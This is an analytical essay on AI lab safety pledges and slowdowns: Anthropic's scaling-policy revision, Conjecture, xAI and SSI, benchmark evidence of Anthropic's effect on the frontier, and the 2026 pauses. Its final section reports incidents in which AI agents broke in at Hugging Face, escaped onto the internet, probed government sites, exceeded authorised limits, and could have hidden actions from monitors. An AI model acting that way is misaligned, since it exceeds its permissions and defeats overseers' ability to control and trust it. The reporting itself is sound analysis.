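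Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and he led the work on version 3.0. He says he never meant them to bring about a voluntary pause. He wanted the fear of embarrassment to make companies work harder on safeguards, and he now thinks firm commitments are harder to get right than he had believed. A company that guesses wrong about the future may work on the wrong protections, or meet the letter of a rule that its staff consider pointless. He worries, for example, that focusing on theft of the weights may have drawn attention away from many duller security improvements. He thinks people work harder towards an ambitious but achievable target than towards one that is probably out of reach.

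He also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would backfire in the present political climate, because the company would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He is probably right that rivals would not stop just because Anthropic did, but it is less clear that nobody would pay attention. If a company as large as Anthropic had become by November 2026 paused training for fear of its own product, the decision would be hard to dismiss as a stunt. Williams and Freund similarly argue that a pause would have been a credible signal and might have moved others to act. They doubt that publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable, while releasing the model anyway, would have the same effect.

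### What the old policy achieved

Anthropic claims that the original policy led it to build better safeguards, particularly classifiers, separate systems that detect and block dangerous questions and answers. Karnofsky agrees that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like the RSP, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort. Their accounts are still good evidence that the policy changed what the company did, even though Anthropic never had to pause.

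Anthropic also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the ideas behind such frameworks helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now adopted one. Anthropic was the first to publish such a framework, but in the first version it credited METR, then called ARC Evals, and Paul Christiano with developing the general approach, and said it had also drawn on government proposals.

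The laws mostly adopted the idea that companies should publish their safety plans. Karnofsky says regulators have not come close to requiring developers to pause in specified circumstances. He thinks they find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, Anthropic made a law on pausing less likely by dropping its pledge, because it could have shown that a leading company can operate under such a rule.

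### Does open withdrawal break the promise?

Anthropic announced the change before any known case in which it would have had to pause, published the new text and gave its reasons, so it did not break its word by the ordinary standard for changing one's mind. Williams and Freund compare this with keeping the promise and falling behind, and with keeping it on paper and invoking the exception when the time came. The latter would have given the company a reason to play down its models' risks. They disliked the new policy at first but came to think that honesty about its limits was better than a promise the company would not keep.

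However, a conditional promise is valuable only because it binds later, when keeping it is hard. Suppose a man promises to hand over his car keys if he gets drunk, then withdraws the promise after his second drink. He has not broken it, but his friends would have been foolish to rely on it. Anthropic withdrew its promise when its leaders thought they might reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky argues that withdrawing at the last moment would have been worse. He is right, since people now have time to adjust, but Anthropic still withdrew the promise because it expected keeping it to require too great a sacrifice.

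Anthropic said from the start that it could amend the policy. The board had to approve any change after consulting the trust, and the company had to publish the change before acting on it. But in the same passage, Anthropic said it expected most updates to be "incremental", and it gave an extreme emergency as the case in which it might loosen the rules substantially. Karnofsky has written that the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly describes the October 2024 version but greatly overstates the warning in the first version.

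Karnofsky also calls the old duty to pause "implied", while accepting that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. Anthropic's original announcement used the word "implicitly" about the requirement to pause, but the policy itself contained the words "we commit to pause". One critic replied that if Anthropic had meant to pause only on condition that others made equivalent commitments, it could have written that.

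Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on the pledge. The strength of their complaint depends on when they did so. An engineer who joined Anthropic in early 2024 because it had promised to stop if necessary had no reason to expect it to drop the promise because of ordinary competition. Someone who joined a year later could have found the broader exception in the footnote, though the first page still described a public commitment. Karnofsky began arguing for the change in February 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated that description in May. The description was still accurate, since one adviser's proposal was not yet company policy, but by then the company had reason to emphasise the exception and did not.

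Anthropic had described its original policy to the British government as unilateral, and a minister could reasonably have concluded from this that legislation was less urgent. The company had also signed the Seoul pledge. Its revised policy lets it proceed when it considers the risk from systems like its own to be high, which is hard to reconcile with that pledge, though the signatories kept the right to change their approach.

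Anthropic is more likely to have broken a smaller promise. In its 2023 announcement, it said it was committed to writing the safeguards for ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and still called its higher levels "largely undefined" nine months later. Anthropic could answer that it had adopted ASL-3 only as a precaution, and that it had openly dropped the related promise about tests in March 2025. But it dropped that promise less than two months before it would have had to keep it.

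## Conjecture, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

People who feared AI continued to found AI companies after Anthropic, including Conjecture in 2022, xAI in 2023 and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. Conjecture promised to keep secret any research that could speed up AI, and SSI's founder said the company would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Elon Musk signed a public call for a pause in the same month he set up xAI.

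### Conjecture's secrecy rules

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour set up Conjecture in London over the winter of 2021–22 to do alignment research. Leahy and Black had helped found EleutherAI, a research collective that built and gave away large language models. Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. They included Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. Sam Bankman-Fried also invested.

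Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (July 2022) covers information that could bring AGI sooner, such as code, techniques and theories that make AI systems faster to train. Conjecture also told its staff not to reveal that it was using, or was interested in using, a technique that others had already published, because this would draw attention to the technique. Anthropic's later rule on publication covered only its own research.

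Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know about the project.
- **Private:** members of named groups may know, but nobody may publish anything about it.
- **Public:** anyone may know.

Any new project that could conceivably improve capabilities was to start as secret. It could become private only if everyone on the project and a coordinator agreed, and public only if everyone on the project agreed again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy.

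Conjecture justified the strictness by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is only 21% (0.95^30). Even at 99% each, it is 74%.

The coordinator was Leahy, the chief executive. He had access to every secret and private project, and he decided whether a leak had been deliberate. An employee who leaked deliberately would be dismissed. If Leahy came under suspicion, Alfour would judge him. Critics in the AI-safety community pointed out in 2023 that this gave Leahy a great deal of power. Other employees might not know enough about the company's work to tell whether it was making AI more dangerous.

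The policy restricts what Conjecture shares, not what it builds, so the company could have trained a frontier model in secret without breaking it. Outsiders also can't check whether Conjecture followed the policy, because a lab hiding a breakthrough looks the same to them as a lab that hasn't made one.

### Conjecture's models and later course

The same critics doubted that the secrecy would last, because Leahy had changed his mind about releasing models before. In 2019 he planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2, was persuaded to wait, and released it a week after OpenAI released the original in full. By 2021 he argued that publishing large models would help alignment research. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which it believed to be the largest language model of its kind that anyone could download. The critics also blamed EleutherAI for helping to start Stability AI, which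 raised $100 million and released most of its work openly.

None of this broke Conjecture's policy, which came later and did not apply to earlier conduct. GPT-NeoX-20B did not advance the frontier. It was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which was almost two years old by then. It may have accelerated the field a little by giving more people a model to work on, but some of those people were safety researchers.

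The critics worried that Conjecture's own models could lead it to speed up the race later. Leahy planned to build products on language models that the company kept to itself. If one of these products succeeded, a competitor could copy it using a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train a state-of-the-art model of its own or pay a frontier lab for access, and either choice would speed up the race. Conjecture called the critics' review a "hit piece" that contained inaccuracies and attacked outdated strategies. The critics accepted that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

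Their prediction does not seem to have come true. Conjecture's first product, a transcription service, had attracted little attention by mid-2023, and the company does not appear to have released a frontier model since. In late 2022 it had turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow and limit. It published few details of the plan because of its secrecy policy, so other researchers could not tell whether the plan was promising. Several of its researchers left after the change. Conjecture tried to raise a larger sum from investors close to effective altruism but mostly failed, and its growth then slowed.

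Conjecture had hoped other organisations would copy the policy, but by its own account, many praised it and none publicly adopted anything similar. In October 2026, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described Conjecture as an alignment start-up and mentioned its work on cognitive emulation.

### Musk's signature and xAI

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March, with Musk among the signatories. They asked for a six-month pause on every system more powerful than GPT-4, complained of an "out-of-control race", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. Journalists discovered the new company only in mid-April, so people who read the letter in March did not know that one of its most famous signatories was starting a lab.

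Many people suspected that Musk wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up. A pause would have suited him, since xAI had no model yet. It announced its first, Grok, in November 2023, after the proposed six-month pause would have ended, and xAI's own tests showed that Grok was weaker than GPT-4. So xAI did what the letter asked without giving anything up.

Musk says he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he decided to build a good AI himself. He has also said that he never expected the labs to agree. This position is consistent, because someone can want everybody to stop without being willing to stop alone, and Anthropic has reasoned in much the same way. But Musk was preparing for the letter to fail while he asked the public to take it seriously, and he should have said so.

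Musk planned to make AI safe by making it as curious as possible. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would not wipe out humanity, because humans are an interesting part of it. This is not very reassuring, because an AI could find humans interesting and still harm them, as scientists do with laboratory mice.

Musk funded xAI with his own fortune and then with money from conventional investors, so he did not need donors who cared about safety. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. It also built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in only about four months.

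xAI did make two commitments of its own. It began as a benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges directors to consider the public good as well as profit. It had given up that status by May 2024 without any announcement, and the change became widely known only in August 2025. In the meantime, Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

In its second commitment, the Seoul pledge, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It published a draft on time, but the draft applied only to future models not yet in development. xAI said it would finish the framework within three months but missed that deadline. In July it released Grok 4. Musk called it the smartest AI in the world, and it did lead on some tests. xAI published the final framework six weeks later. The framework's main test for the risk of losing control measured how often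 a model lies under pressure, and xAI considered a model acceptable if it lied less than half the time.

xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025. SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026, valuing it at about $250 billion, and Musk said the deal would help him put data centres in orbit. SpaceX has gone on releasing new versions of Grok. Musk controls SpaceX, so he could still slow the work down if he wanted to, but nothing he signed in 2023 obliges him to.

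### Safe Superintelligence's only product

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he founded SSI with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Sutskever told Bloomberg at the time that the company's first product would be the safe superintelligence and that it would "not do anything else up until then," as quoted by GZERO Media. He said he meant safe as in nuclear safety, not as in moderating online content.

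On its website, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) says it plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, which is not a promise to go slowly. It chose to have no products in order to protect its researchers from commercial pressure. SSI has not publicly explained how it would measure whether safety was ahead, or who outside the company would judge.

A lab that sells nothing is less likely to set off a rush like the one after ChatGPT, but it can still develop more advanced AI in private. The public would then get none of the gradual preparation that Altman says iterative deployment provides.

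Investors accepted these terms. According to Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), the company raised its first $1 billion in September 2024 from funds including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and NFDG, the fund run by Friedman and Gross. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. None of the named investors is known for funding AI safety. Meta reportedly tried and failed to buy SSI that summer, but Gross left to join Meta. Sutskever, who took over as chief executive, told staff and investors, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

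In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial investment" in SSI and said that its newest chips would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. NVIDIA did not disclose the sum, but Reuters and Bloomberg reported that it was roughly $5 billion, according to it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*. That would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts the staff at around 50, so SSI has raised about $160 million per employee.

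Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the frontier labs, says that before it invested in SSI, the company gave it rare access to research that the public has not seen.

Sutskever loosened the promise in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said SSI might release a product before achieving superintelligence, partly because superintelligence could take a long time and partly because he saw value in having powerful AI out in the world. Even if SSI went straight for superintelligence, he expected to release it gradually. He now pictured a system that would learn different jobs by doing them after its release, rather than one that already knew everything.

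This changes what the original promise means. If the system becomes superintelligent by learning on the job, SSI has to release it before it is superintelligent. Sutskever was open about the change and made it before SSI had released anything, so people who relied on the old promise had fair warning. But SSI has not revised its public description of itself. In the announcement with Nvidia eight months later, it still claimed to have "one goal and one product".

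So far SSI has kept even the stricter version. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI would launch a model that month, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near, but no launch followed. According to *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, SSI had released no model, product or research paper in its 29 months as of 14 November. FutureSearch gave it a 5% chance of showing anything before the end of the year.

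### What the promises cost

A company without a frontier model gives up little by agreeing to hold one back. Musk's signature is the clearest example, because xAI could not have trained anything stronger than GPT-4 during the six months in question.

SSI's silence would have been very expensive for a company that needed customers. Anthropic found it costly to keep the first Claude private even for less than a year. SSI has avoided most of that cost because investors have given it billions of dollars without seeing any revenue. Refusing Meta's offer showed that Sutskever was serious about staying independent, but it did not test SSI's promise to release nothing. That promise will be tested if SSI builds a model as good as its rivals' and investors start asking when SSI will sell it. FutureSearch does not expect SSI to have a frontier-class model until around 2031, but with so little public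 information this is little more than a guess.

Conjecture's promise probably hurt it more, relative to its size, than xAI's and Safe Superintelligence's promises hurt them. It needed support from researchers and donors, who could not judge work they were not allowed to see. The public benefit was probably small, since a start-up with $10 million was unlikely to discover much that the large labs would not soon find. If it did discover something important and kept it secret, it deserves credit, but outsiders cannot know whether it did.

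Of the three companies, only xAI is known to have reached the frontier, and it missed its own deadline for the safety framework just as it was getting there. To keep that promise, xAI only had to finish a document whose limits it could choose, but it released Grok 4 before doing so.

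## How much Anthropic has moved the frontier since 2024

Anthropic has been at or near the frontier for much longer than xAI. Outside researchers have published enough test scores to estimate how far Anthropic's models have pushed the frontier. In 2026, the company also let one group study how fast its unreleased models were improving.

### Anthropic's records on Epoch's index

Judging which model is most capable overall requires a measure that combines many tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch uses a method that examiners developed for comparing pupils who sat different papers. It gives each AI model an ability C, and gives each benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) a difficulty D and a slope a. It then looks for the values that best fit the known results under this formula:

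expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability.

Epoch normally counts a model as a record-setter if it scores strictly higher than every model released before it. In Epoch's 2026 tables, four Claude models had done this by June 2026.

| Model | Released | Previous record | Score | Step |
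|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 125.8 | 126.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 128.8 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 154.7 | 155.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

Anthropic's four steps add up to 4.0 points, about 11 per cent of the 36.7-point rise in the record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Fable 5. Anthropic set no records between June 2024 and February 2026, while its rivals raised the record from 130.0 to 154.7, two thirds of the total rise.

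Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If no other model passed Fable 5 in between, this was a fifth record, about 1.5 points above the previous one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 166, though Fable 5.1 still beat it on software engineering, 167 to 164. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 also leads a separate index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65.

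### Why the sum can mislead

How much a lab raises the record depends heavily on who releases first. Suppose the record is 150 and two labs finish models that score 160 and 162. If the 160 model comes out first, its lab raises the record by ten points and the other lab raises it by two. If the 162 model comes out first, its lab raises the record by twelve points and the other lab doesn't raise it at all.

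Adding up the steps also doesn't show how much sooner the frontier arrived. The record rose by about 1.3 points a month between March 2024 and June 2026, so four points equal about three months of progress at that rate. But if Anthropic had released nothing and its rivals had done exactly what they did, the frontier would have been lower only until a rival passed each Claude model. For Fable 5.1, this would have taken two days, because Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September.

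Anthropic's rivals might have behaved differently without it. GPT-4's record stood for a year before Claude 3 Opus beat it, and over the next 27 months the record rose by nearly 36 points. Some of that rise may have been a response to a new competitor. But OpenAI would have built stronger models anyway, and Google was competing too, so the timing is weak evidence that Anthropic caused the rise. Labs also copy each other. If a rival sets a record using a method it learned from Anthropic, the rival gets credit for the whole gain. Anthropic likewise gets full credit for gains that build on rivals' work, and its founders had learned a lot about scaling language models at OpenAI.

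A count of released models also leaves out models that a lab uses only internally, even if they help it build the next generation. And Epoch revises its scores. It has published both 167 and 166 for Astra, and a one-point revision is about as large as the margin by which Anthropic typically sets a record.

### Time horizons

The testing organisation METR measures AI progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and having AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

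Claude models have often led on this measure. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of about 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But the tasks it completed 80% of the time were only 27 minutes long, about the same as for older models. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, compared with about six and a half hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released the same month.

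Time horizons on METR's tasks had recently been doubling about every four months, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI that February amounted to roughly three and a half months of progress. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 beat the previous record by only about three weeks of progress. One likely reason for the difference is that METR's tasks were mostly about software, where Claude models are strongest.

METR warns against relying on its longest estimates. The upper end of its range for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which it thought was probably noise from too little data. For Claude Mythos Preview, in the spring of 2026, it reported only "at least 16 hours", because it considered longer estimates unreliable with the tasks it had.

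In November, METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of these tests useful.

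Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's own data support him. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours or less on real work, whereas METR's tests had put a model from that spring at 16 hours or more. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. But Hong (2026) also found, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that neither of the top two models on Epoch's index met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

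### METR's study inside Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague review that person's work.

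METR saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training methods, computing power, headcount and code. It also interviewed staff about fifteen times. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and, partway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. This was a loss, because that division would help show how far Anthropic differs from an ordinary AI company.

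METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the measurement includes three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated unreleased models by when most of Anthropic's employees could use them. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

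The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

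Most of the METR staff on the project concluded, from this and from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

This estimate compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace and doesn't measure how fast the whole frontier is moving. METR acknowledges it may have overstated the acceleration if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. Epoch's tables give some reason to suspect this, since most of the comparison period falls in the twenty months when Anthropic set no records. A lab that had fallen behind and was catching up would also speed up relative to its own past.

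METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI mostly helped by assisting human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but staff reported "signs of life". It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

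The public cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much Anthropic is accelerating AI, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could say only where the redactions mattered. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster. His reasoning fits Anthropic's 2023 policy of not publishing capabilities research.

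### Anthropic's own figures

In its public risk report that August, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In September, it again found no sustained doubling caused by AI. These statements are compatible with METR's estimate, because METR's factor of two covers every cause of the faster pace, including hiring, whereas Anthropic was assessing only the part due to AI.

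A rough calculation shows how both could be right. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without AI. AI then multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 / 1.2), which is less than double. With METR's high figure of 3 and the same 80 per cent, AI multiplied the pace by about 2.1. METR's evidence therefore does not establish whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace.

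Anthropic's public wording was still more reassuring than its private view. According to Brinsa, the unredacted August report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

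A doubling in the speed of AI progress can trigger Anthropic's remaining duties to delay, even if AI plausibly caused only a large part of the doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

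Anthropic's other figures are more dramatic but harder to convert into a measure of speed. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure.

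Neither percentage measures how much Claude speeds up research. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without speeding it up if it worked no faster than the people it replaced. It could also speed up all of the research as an assistant without leading any of it.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff also estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, objecting to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and had found that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no".

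Even an accurate twelvefold gain would not make the company twelve times faster. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes only the coding 12 times as fast, the same work takes 54 per cent of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), so research as a whole is about 1.8 times as fast. In a discussion of Anthropic's code output under a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one participant similarly said that AI let his team test more product ideas more cheaply, but they found good ones about as often as before.

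### How much sooner the frontier arrived

Anthropic has clearly led the field at times, usually by a small margin and more often in software than elsewhere. WPXI reported that when Amodei announced a training delay in November 2026, he said American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, and rivals would have done the same work without Anthropic, its models have moved the frontier forward by at most a few months.

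Nobody can measure the rest of Anthropic's effect on the frontier, because it depends on what others would have done if the company hadn't existed. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and strengthened it. OpenAI would also have had one fewer close rival, and some of the billions invested in Anthropic might have gone outside AI. Anthropic has probably accelerated AI on balance, since it added a well-funded competitor to a field in which labs hurry to match each other, but no benchmark can show whether the speedup was weeks or years.

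A lead of the same length is also worth more when progress is faster. If a lab doubles its pace, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

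## The slowdowns that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses and delays in 2026, using similar words for quite different steps. Delaying a release keeps a finished model from customers, but the company's staff can still use it to build the next one. Pausing training stops work on a stronger model, though the company can still sell the models it has. A company can also slow training without stopping it, for example by moving researchers to safety work or checking its models more closely.

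| Company | What it held back | Reason | Length | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Danger to the public | About four months from February | June |
| OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks in summer | By 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | As above | Several weeks | 28 August |
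| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | Astra's hacking ability | About four weeks from 7 August | 3 September |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Apparently, break-ins by its own models | Several weeks in summer | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of frontier models | A model's escape onto the internet | 11 days from 20 September | 1 October |
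| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within authorised limits | Open | None known |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | Precaution | At least six weeks from November | January 2027 or later |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | Open | When detection improves |
| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | Precaution | 14 days per model | A trial |

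### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes how the company responded to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI first stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and work on products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

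OpenAI was also worried about Astra, which it had not yet released. On 7 August it said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards against hacking, as its own safety policy required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this was the first time a frontier lab had made such a commitment because of a model's hacking abilities. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under stricter security rules. When it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the delay, so outsiders can't tell how much time it lost.

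OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause covered internal use of frontier models as well as reinforcement learning. Sources disagree about when it began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, says OpenAI decided to pause hours after it disclosed other incidents on 25 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI later said it had resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start at 20 September. OpenAI may have stopped some work at once and the rest a few days later.

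OpenAI had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these before it restarted. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, from a statement reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

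Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within its limits. By November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index, so shelving GPT-6.1 does not seem to have held OpenAI back for long.

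### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay of the year was to the release of Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

When OpenAI disclosed its training pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That confidence looked misplaced twelve days later, when Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

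Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes Amodei's proposal in three stages: independent evaluators inside the labs, then coordination among labs in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination that includes China. Anthropic committed only to the first stage, which does not slow anything down by itself. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay was published.

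Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The company had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to. In February, Anthropic had removed the duty to pause from its own policy, so the policy probably did not require the delay.

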